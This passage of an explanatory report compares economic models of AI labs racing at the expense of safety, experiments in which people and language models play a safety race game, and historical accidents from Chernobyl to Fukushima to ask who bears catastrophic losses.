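Tan's main remedy is a liability charge that makes the loss private again. In his model, a charge of twice the shared loss, which is the total harm to the two actors, eliminates the suicide region. He concedes that nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe, but argues that it would still deter developers because they cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. Sharing the prize with the loser also reduces the pressure to race, because coming second no longer means getting nothing.

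### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

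Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning would fail if leaving the race protected a firm from the disaster.

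In this model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. By contrast, two rivals are often the worst case in Polborn's earlier model. Restrictions in that model reduce only competitive strength, whereas safety in the later one uses up resources that could have gone to speed. Advice about how many firms should be in the race therefore depends on the assumption about what they give up for safety.

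Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can sometimes improve safety, especially when there are few firms, because developers can then invest in both speed and safety. The article adds that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer path should lead its competitors to slow down too. On this account, executives who warn about AI while building it may be sincere when they ask for regulation, because they may want a rule that also binds their rivals.

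### Three laboratories and a common hazard

Gan uses a quantitative model of a race between three AI laboratories. The race spans what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A slower lab has more time to gain safety knowledge before it reaches each new level of capability.

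A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, so d and b are both 1. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. For example, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

A lab would lose everything it has in a catastrophe, but it does not count all the harm it causes by moving fast. With three equal labs, the other two bear two thirds of the expected loss from any hazard one lab adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

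He then asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which labs discount future gains. For a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In Gan's calibration r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those points, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

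| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with both the contest and the hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

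Gan divides the 69-point gap in catastrophe probability between two forces, the contest and the hazard externality, and their shares depend on which one he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the probability falls by 63 points, so the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap and the externality for 9 percent. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent and the externality for 61 percent. The averages are 65 percent for the contest and 35 percent for the externality. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large.

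The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed the 50 percent research share and chose κ so that racing labs would select it. The 18 months for a race is therefore an input rather than a prediction, and the model calculates the 69 months under a common rule from these inputs.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

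In the model, a prudent lab acting alone does little to protect itself. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent, and the drop is only 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. The prudent lab gives up almost all chance of the prize and is still more likely than not to lose everything.

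Spending more on safety helps less than one might hope because of what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs raise their capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

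Only a binding common rule or complete openness would remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab equally. Each lab would then take the whole hazard into account, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the competition would remain.

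### Harm that no competitor counts

Gan's common rule maximises what the labs stand to gain. It leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so a rule that included them might be even stricter.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models damages of this kind. Firms in many sectors decide when to adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. Gradual adoption is best for society, but firms that do not count all the damages depart from it, even when there is no prize for coming first. If the damages are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally does not restore the best path.

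### The models compared

| Model | Who bears the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The unsafe developer alone, in the main version | In a short race, safe work spreads only if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s) |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | Enmity gives teams a reason to give up safety for speed |
| Stafford and colleagues | Both states | A hostile state slightly behind takes the most risk, and safer technology can backfire |
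| Polborn | Every player | All players match the most reckless one |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both actors | Restraint can be stable if the disaster costs more than moving first gains |
| Tan | Both actors | The size of the disaster does not slow a race already under way |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, in the race or not | Above a critical market size, firms race at an expected loss |
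| Gan | Every lab | Three labs take 18 months where a common rule would take 69 |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Partly people other than the adopting firms | Adoption departs from the gradual path that is best for society |

The middle column lists assumptions. Modellers choose how to divide the losses when they set the payoffs, so none of these results can establish who would bear the losses from an actual accident. Making the reckless developer bear the loss doesn't guarantee safety either, since developers in Han's short race stay reckless at high levels of risk.

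The models also offer little insight into selection, even where some developers escape the disaster. In Han's model, a developer that loses its gains stays in business, and recklessness declines only if developers copy safer ones.

Polborn and Gan also assume that players know the correct odds, which real actors rarely do. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, was prepared to stop if the chance of destroying the earth exceeded about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy", because the important risk was that the physicists had picked the wrong model.

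## Experiments: do people take care when the loss is private or shared?

Race models predict what players will do if they understand the payoffs and act on them. To test whether people behave that way, researchers have paid participants to play similar games. A careless player risks only their own earnings in some experiments and the whole group's earnings in others.

### A race with a private loss

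Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race model of Han and colleagues into a two-person game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without seeing the rival's choice for that round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

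Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. As in the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a setback did not reduce the rival's earnings.

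The payoff formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better reply to either rival. At 60 and 90 percent, Safe is the better reply to a Safe rival, but Unsafe is still the better reply to an Unsafe rival, because the Safe player comes second and gets no prize. A large private loss therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that both players will choose Safe.

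Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected attitudes to risk to predict Unsafe play. They measured these attitudes by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished: 97 at 10 percent, 104 at 60 percent and 139 at 90 percent.

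The data supported neither expectation. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Their choice of gamble did not predict whether they played Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent condition after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than in the other two, so a private loss may deter people a little. But South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the others, and the difference in play is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

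After these null results, the researchers ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which produced the experiment's best-known findings. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the payoffs, since playing Safe against an Unsafe rival is unrewarding. People who started with Unsafe also tended to play it more later.

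The evidence that falling behind made participants play Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this effect. Participants who were behind played Unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This link is just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each person's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own overall level of Unsafe play, neither the rival's last move nor the gap between the players quite reaches significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect pairs that were more reckless than others throughout.

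One rule of the game also made second place safer than it would be in a real race, where a reckless company in second place can have an accident too. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always plays Unsafe can play Safe once and Unsafe from then on. That player stays half a step behind, never faces a setback and earns about 17 points on average, more than twice the 7 points from playing Unsafe throughout.

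### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the humans played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Google models.

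For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates of Unsafe play at each level of maximum risk. (The figures are rounded, and the human ones leave out the first round.)

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
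| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

As deterrence predicts, the Google models played Unsafe less often when the private loss was more likely. Claude Opus 5 showed the largest shift, playing Unsafe almost always when the chance of loss was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious model overall, but its caution can't be a response to the risk, because it played Safe just as often at 10 percent, where Unsafe has the higher expected payoff.

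People also varied more than any single model. Pham and colleagues used a clustering method to sort sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. For GPT-5-nano, 95 percent of sequences fell into three patterns, and for the two Claude models, almost all fell into two. The models' range was probably narrowed by playing against copies of themselves, whereas the human participants played against strangers.

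It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time.

Instructions affected the models much more than personal attitudes affected people. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models at six levels, from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the least raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let such a model make its decisions could get careful or reckless play by rewording the prompt.

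### When the whole group loses

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested whether a group would reach a shared target if every member stood to lose when it failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the set-up. Six people each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing the rest of their money.

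Most groups missed the target. Even when the chance of loss was 90 percent, only about half of them reached it.

A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves a player with €20 for certain if the others also pay their share. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40 but may lose it, so the expected amount is €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Missing the target at 10 percent risk therefore need not be a mistake. At 90 percent risk, players in a group that cooperates keep five times what they could expect if nobody paid, but about half the groups still failed.

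Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found conditions in which a shared loss works much better. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

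When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. In each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after they had bought. All 20 suffered the loss. They proposed targets of about 167 chips on average but bought fewer than 80. Only four groups bought more than 100, which cut their chance of disaster to between 80 and 93 percent, and in all four cases the wheel set a threshold higher than the group's total. Most players bought less than they had pledged.

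The prices explain much of the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. The loss is shared, but this player's decision determines whether it happens, so the loss deters them almost as a private one would.

When the threshold is unknown, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so someone who spends €1 on a chip gets back €0.20, while the group as a whole gets €2. The laboratories in Gan's model face the same externality.

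In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* varied how uncertain the threshold was. Theory predicts that collective action succeeds when the uncertainty is small and fails when it is large, and people's behaviour did change sharply near the predicted dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists somewhere than when there is no threshold.

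### Private and shared loss in one design

Together, these results don't show whether private or shared losses deter risk-taking better. The race had two players who could not talk and who could lose a prize by playing Safe. Barrett and Dannenberg's game had ten players who could announce their plans and were not competing for anything. If one group behaved more carefully than the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

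A fair test would run the same race twice and change only who suffers the setback. Fernández Domingos and Han tested only private risk, which they list among their study's limitations. In a theoretical analysis, Han and colleagues found little difference between private and shared risk in a short race. People who care mainly about beating their rival might respond differently to the two risks, since a disaster that ruins both companies puts neither behind the other.

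*Cooperation in a risky world* comes closer to a direct comparison. Its participants decided how much to contribute to a common good whose return depended on chance. In one version a single random draw applied to the whole group, and in the other each member had a separate draw. People cooperated about equally in both, whether they played once or several times. But the versions differed in whether members shared the same luck, not in whether one person's carelessness would harm only that person or the whole group.

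### Would selection do better than deterrence?

If private losses deter people only weakly, the hopeful argument has to rely on selection, which none of these experiments measured. Participants who suffered a setback received a smaller bonus, but the setback never reduced their resources in a later race or kept them out of one.

The payoffs in the race indicate what selection might do. Suppose some players always choose Safe and the rest always choose Unsafe, players meet at random, and each type grows in proportion to its average earnings. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe players take over from any starting mix. At 60 percent, they take over unless more than about 68 percent of players start as Safe. At 90 percent, Safe players take over if they make up more than about 3 percent of the population. A population that starts half Safe and half Unsafe therefore ends up all Unsafe at 60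 percent and all Safe at 90 percent, even though real participants behaved almost identically in the two conditions.

Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model, which includes players who copy their rival's last move, shows a similar contrast. Pham and colleagues report that when players reliably imitate whoever earns more, the model predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent at a maximum risk of 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much less reliable to match what people did. In the best-fitting version, players who compare themselves with someone earning 50 points more copy that person only 62 percent of the time. People may therefore be slow to change their behaviour even when prudence clearly earns more.

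### Small stakes and short games

The sums at risk were small. A winner who had played Unsafe throughout against a Safe rival stood to lose about £2.40, and a separate £2 participation payment was not at risk. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. Someone who gambles with a bonus may be more careful with a company or a life, so these experiments could understate how well private losses deter risk-taking.

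Other features of the race have the opposite effect. Participants knew the exact odds and saw their accumulated risk on the screen after every round, whereas a company developing a new technology has to guess. The setback also came only at the end, so participants could not learn from an early accident and play more carefully afterwards, as an organisation might after a smaller accident.

Participants also bore the results of their own choices, whereas a company's manager may have left before the accident happens.

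## Accident records: chemical plants, oil wells and reactors

In the experiments, the researchers decided beforehand who would lose money when something went wrong. In a real accident, who bears the losses depends on the wind, the design of the plant, the courts and how much a government is willing to pay. The losses fell very differently in five famous accidents at three nuclear plants, a pesticide factory and an oil well.

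### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and part of its core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

Very little radioactivity escaped. *Nuclear Incidents*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that some gas got out but the containment building around the reactor held. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. According to the US Department of Energy, the accident caused no injuries or deaths. GPU Nuclear Corporation, which operated the plant, published an account of the releases and doses, but four federal agencies and the state of Pennsylvania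 also studied them, so the evidence does not come only from the company.

Most of the physical damage was to the owner's property. The reactor had been in commercial service for only about three months and never ran again. Cleaning it up took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, some of which came from insurers, customers and governments. The owner stayed in business and restarted the undamaged reactor next door in 1985.

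The containment building protected the neighbours, although the reactor was lost. Containment keeps more of the damage from a meltdown on the owner's property, so the owner bears a larger share of the loss. *Nuclear Incidents* adds that a containment building would have made the Chernobyl accident much less severe.

### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing a reactor at low power with its safety systems switched off. The power surged, and steam explosions destroyed the reactor. UNSCEAR's *Health Effects due to Radiation from the Chernobyl Accident* (2011), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, reports that radioactive material escaped for about ten days. Most of the public's dose came from iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and caesium-137, which takes 30 years. The reactor released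 about 9 percent as much caesium-137 as all atmospheric nuclear weapons tests combined.

Fragments of fuel fell within a few tens of kilometres of the reactor, while gases and fine particles travelled thousands. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has reconstructed their route. The first plume passed over Belarus and Lithuania towards Sweden and Finland. Later winds carried material to Poland and Romania, and in early May across the Black Sea to Turkey. The Soviet authorities did not announce the accident immediately, but the releases were so large that Scandinavian countries soon detected them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1995) notes that instruments in Canada, Japan and the United States also detected the fallout, and that only the southern hemisphere escaped it.

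Rain largely determined where the caesium fell. Land usually counts as contaminated above 37,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 per square metre, about ten times the level that weapons tests had left in Europe.

| Country | Land above the threshold (km²) | Share of the caesium-137 that fell on Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57,900 | 24% |
| Belarus | 46,500 | 33.5% |
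| Ukraine | 41,900 | 20% |
| Sweden | 12,000 | 4.4% |
| Finland | 11,500 | 4.3% |
| Austria | 8,600 | 2.7% |
| Norway | 5,200 | 2.3% |
| Bulgaria | 4,800 | 2.8% |

The areas come from the IAEA, and Izrael, De Cort and colleagues (1996) calculated the shares in *The atlas of cesium-137 contamination of Europe after the Chernobyl accident*. The IAEA's own shares differ, at 30 percent for Russia and only 23 percent for Belarus. By both sets of figures, roughly a quarter of the caesium fell on European countries outside these three Soviet republics.

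Radioactive contamination was much lower abroad than near the plant. SSI (1996), Sweden's radiation protection institute, gives averages of 11,000 becquerels per square metre for Finland, 10,000 for Sweden and 1,200 for Denmark. According to the French institute IRSN (2006), heavy rain raised contamination to as much as 185,000 in parts of Austria and Scandinavia, compared with more than 1,480,000 in the most contaminated areas around the reactor.

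UNSCEAR estimates that by 2005 the Chernobyl accident had given the 98 million people of Belarus, Ukraine and the affected part of Russia an average dose of 1.3 millisieverts each, and 500 million other Europeans an average of 0.3. (A CT scan gives about 10.) Distance cut the dose per person to less than a quarter, but five times as many people received it. The total dose was therefore about as large in the rest of Europe, at 130,000 person-sieverts, as in the three republics, at 125,000. For Three Mile Island, the total was about 20.

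Two workers at Chernobyl died almost immediately, and radiation sickness killed 28 of the 134 plant staff and emergency workers who developed it. Milk contaminated with radioactive iodine gave many children high doses to the thyroid. By 2006, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, of which 15 had been fatal by 2005. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of the cancers to the radiation.

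Those figures add up to 45 deaths, yet estimates of the eventual toll run from several thousand to tens of thousands. The estimates differ widely because most of the total dose went to people who each received very little, and nobody knows whether doses that small cause cancer. A common rule in radiation protection assumes a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, however small the dose. Under that rule, the doses above would cause about 13,000 deaths, half of them outside the three republics. If small doses are harmless, almost none of those deaths would occur. UNSCEAR declined to project a number because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

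The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl plant, so its citizens paid for the response. The state evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 and later resettled another 220,000, and more than half a million people took part in the recovery work. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine inherited the problem. The IAEA reports that they cut back protective measures on farms from the mid-1990s because of economic difficulties, and that radioactivity in farm produce soon rose. Other European countries also had to take measures, such as withdrawing fresh milk from sale. The plant's remaining reactors continued to generate electricity until 2000.

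### Bhopal, 1984

The gas leak at Bhopal in central India spread much less far than the Chernobyl fallout but killed far more people at once. On the night of 2 December 1984, 42 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant. The Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims* identifies the operator as Union Carbide India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. According to the news site Firstpost, the gas reached about 500,000 people, and the slums and villages near the factory suffered most.

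The Supreme Court Observer puts the deaths on the day of the Bhopal disaster at around 3,828. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* reports that the official toll is now 5,295 deaths, with another 568,292 people injured. By 2003, however, officials had awarded compensation for 15,180 deaths. The counts depend on how long after the leak a death can still be included and how strong the evidence linking it to the gas must be. That link is hard to establish when people die years later of common illnesses.

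Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. According to Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy*, the settlement assumed 3,000 deaths and 70,000 injuries. India's Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals counts about 574,000 people who have since received money, so the settlement comes to roughly $820 per recipient. Payments began in November 1992, nearly eight years after the leak. By 2004, interest and changes in the exchange rate had left enough in the fund for the Supreme Court to order a second payment equal to the first. The two payments together average about 53,000 rupees per person.

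In 2010 the government approved extra payments from its own funds for deaths and serious illnesses, and by July 2024 it had awarded 8.9 billion rupees in 53,316 cases. It also asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more than 74 billion rupees on top of the settlement, but the court refused in 2023. Organiser (2023), an Indian magazine, quotes the judges as criticising the government for "gross negligence" because it had never taken out the insurance policy for victims that an earlier judgment required.

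Union Carbide remained independent until 2001, when the chemical company Dow bought it. DW reports that Dow denies any liability on the grounds that it bought the company a decade after the settlement. Any harm beyond the settlement has therefore fallen on the victims and on Indian taxpayers.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

BP lost far more money over an accident that killed far fewer people than Bhopal did. In April 2010, one of its wells blew out off the coast of Louisiana and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosions killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP estimated the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax (Claims Journal, 2016). Without adjusting for inflation, that is about 130 times what Union Carbide paid for Bhopal.

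BP's bill grew for years. In 2010, the company expected to pay about $40 billion. By 2014, it had spent more than $27 billion on compensation and restoring the coast, according to Claims Journal (2014). It had also agreed to pay $4.5 billion in fines and pleaded guilty to felonies related to the workers' deaths and to lying to Congress. A federal judge had found it grossly negligent. Smith (2015) reported a further settlement in *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*.

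The Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council receives up to $8.8 billion of BP's money, in annual payments over 15 years, to repair damage to nature. By the end of 2025, the trustees had put $3.34 billion into 384 projects, according to their *2025 Annual Reports* (2026).

Even so, BP did not bear the whole loss. It expected tax deductions to reduce its cost to $44 billion, so governments would forgo about $17.6 billion in tax. The Los Angeles Times article *15 years after Deepwater Horizon oil spill, lawsuits stall* reports that few of the clean-up workers and residents who blame the spill for their illnesses have received significant compensation.

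BP is still in business. By 2025, its annual report included the spill's remaining costs in a general category with shipping and corporate functions. BP could survive the bill because it was a very large company. A small operator that drilled the same well just as carelessly would probably have gone bankrupt after paying a fraction of it.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. BBC's *Japan Fukushima nuclear plant 'clean-up costs double'* puts the death toll from the earthquake and tsunami at more than 18,000, though people sometimes wrongly attribute those deaths to the reactors. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but Japanese officials have linked more than 2,000 later deaths in Fukushima Prefecture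 to the hardships of the disaster, chiefly evacuation.

Less caesium escaped at Fukushima than at Chernobyl, and much of it blew out over the Pacific. The worst contamination on land was in Fukushima Prefecture, so the accident was fairly local geographically, but its cost was spread more widely.

| Cost, in trillions of yen | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate | Spent by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 5.4 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
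| Decontamination | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Storage of contaminated soil and waste | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 | 12.1 |

The source used here for the government's estimates is *The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster* by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) cites the state auditor, Japan's Board of Audit, for the spending. The official estimate has since risen to 23.4 trillion yen. The Japan News' *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) reports that full-scale removal of the melted fuel has not begun, so the estimate may rise again.

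TEPCO pays evacuees and businesses with money from a state-backed fund, for which the government borrows. Electricity companies repay this debt from their revenue, which comes from customers, according to The Asahi Shimbun. India Environment Portal's *Fukushima nuclear crisis estimated to cost ¥11 trillion* quotes the researcher Oshima, who concluded that the system makes the public pay "through taxes and utility bills". The head of a government panel said in 2016 that TEPCO would inevitably pass some of the cost on to its customers. By March 2016, the public had spent 4.2 trillion yen, or about 33,000 yen per person, according to The Japan Times' *Public cost of Fukushima nuclear accident cleanup topped ¥4.2 trillion* (2016).

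TEPCO is supposed to pay about 17 trillion yen of the total, at 500 billion yen a year, according to The Japan News' *TEPCO’s Restructuring Plan* (2026). At that rate, payment will take 34 years. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), a Japanese news report, cites the Board of Audit's calculation that the state will recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest. The state is counting partly on selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, so recovery will take another 15 years if the share price stays where it is. Until then, taxpayers bear the risk that TEPCO will never earn enough to repay the state.

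The state does so even though Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for the Fukushima accident (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

After the accident, the government effectively nationalised TEPCO, and a state-backed fund is now its largest shareholder. The old shareholders lost control, but the company kept its customers, in an area that accounts for 30 percent of Japan's electricity demand. In January 2026 it restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, but the reactor soon malfunctioned and had to be shut down again. TEPCO expected a loss of 739 billion yen for the year to March 2026, but Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan* reports that it forecasts a return to profit the following year. *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear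 Biz* (2026) reports that it may also sell a majority stake in its non-nuclear business.

The size of the harm probably helped save TEPCO from bankruptcy. A bankrupt company could not have kept compensating evacuees for decades, and Tokyo still needed electricity. When an actor owes outsiders a lot of money and also supplies something they depend on, a government has good reasons to rescue it.

### Local damage, distant losses

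The table divides the main losses among the three groups, counting workers as outsiders.

| Accident | Actor | Rivals | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Lost a reactor and paid much of the clean-up; survived | Stricter regulation | Tiny radiation doses; part of the clean-up cost |
| Chernobyl | Soviet state lost a reactor and paid for the response; broke up in 1991 for other reasons | Public distrust of nuclear power | 45 confirmed deaths, perhaps thousands more; 335,000 people moved; fallout across Europe |
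| Bhopal | Paid $470 million; independent until 2001 | No direct damage | At least 5,295 deaths; more than 500,000 injuries |
| Deepwater Horizon | Paid $44 billion after tax; still in business | Temporary halt to deepwater drilling | 11 deaths; polluted coasts; about $17.6 billion in forgone tax |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Owes about 17 trillion yen; under state control | Long reactor shutdowns | Evacuation; costs to taxpayers and customers |

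The common claim that industrial accidents stay local is right about distance for four of the five, if "local" can include several hundred kilometres of coastline. Chernobyl is the exception, although the highest radiation doses were close to the plant.

The claim that technological catastrophes harm only the reckless actor is mostly wrong about who bears the loss. At Bhopal the damage stayed within one city, but nearly all of it fell on people who had no say in how the plant was run. After Fukushima, the government spread a regional loss over the whole country and several decades. The company responsible bore most of the measured cost only at Three Mile Island and, to a large extent, after Deepwater Horizon. Containment kept the damage inside the owner's plant at Three Mile Island, while BP paid for Deepwater Horizon because American law was strict and the company was rich.

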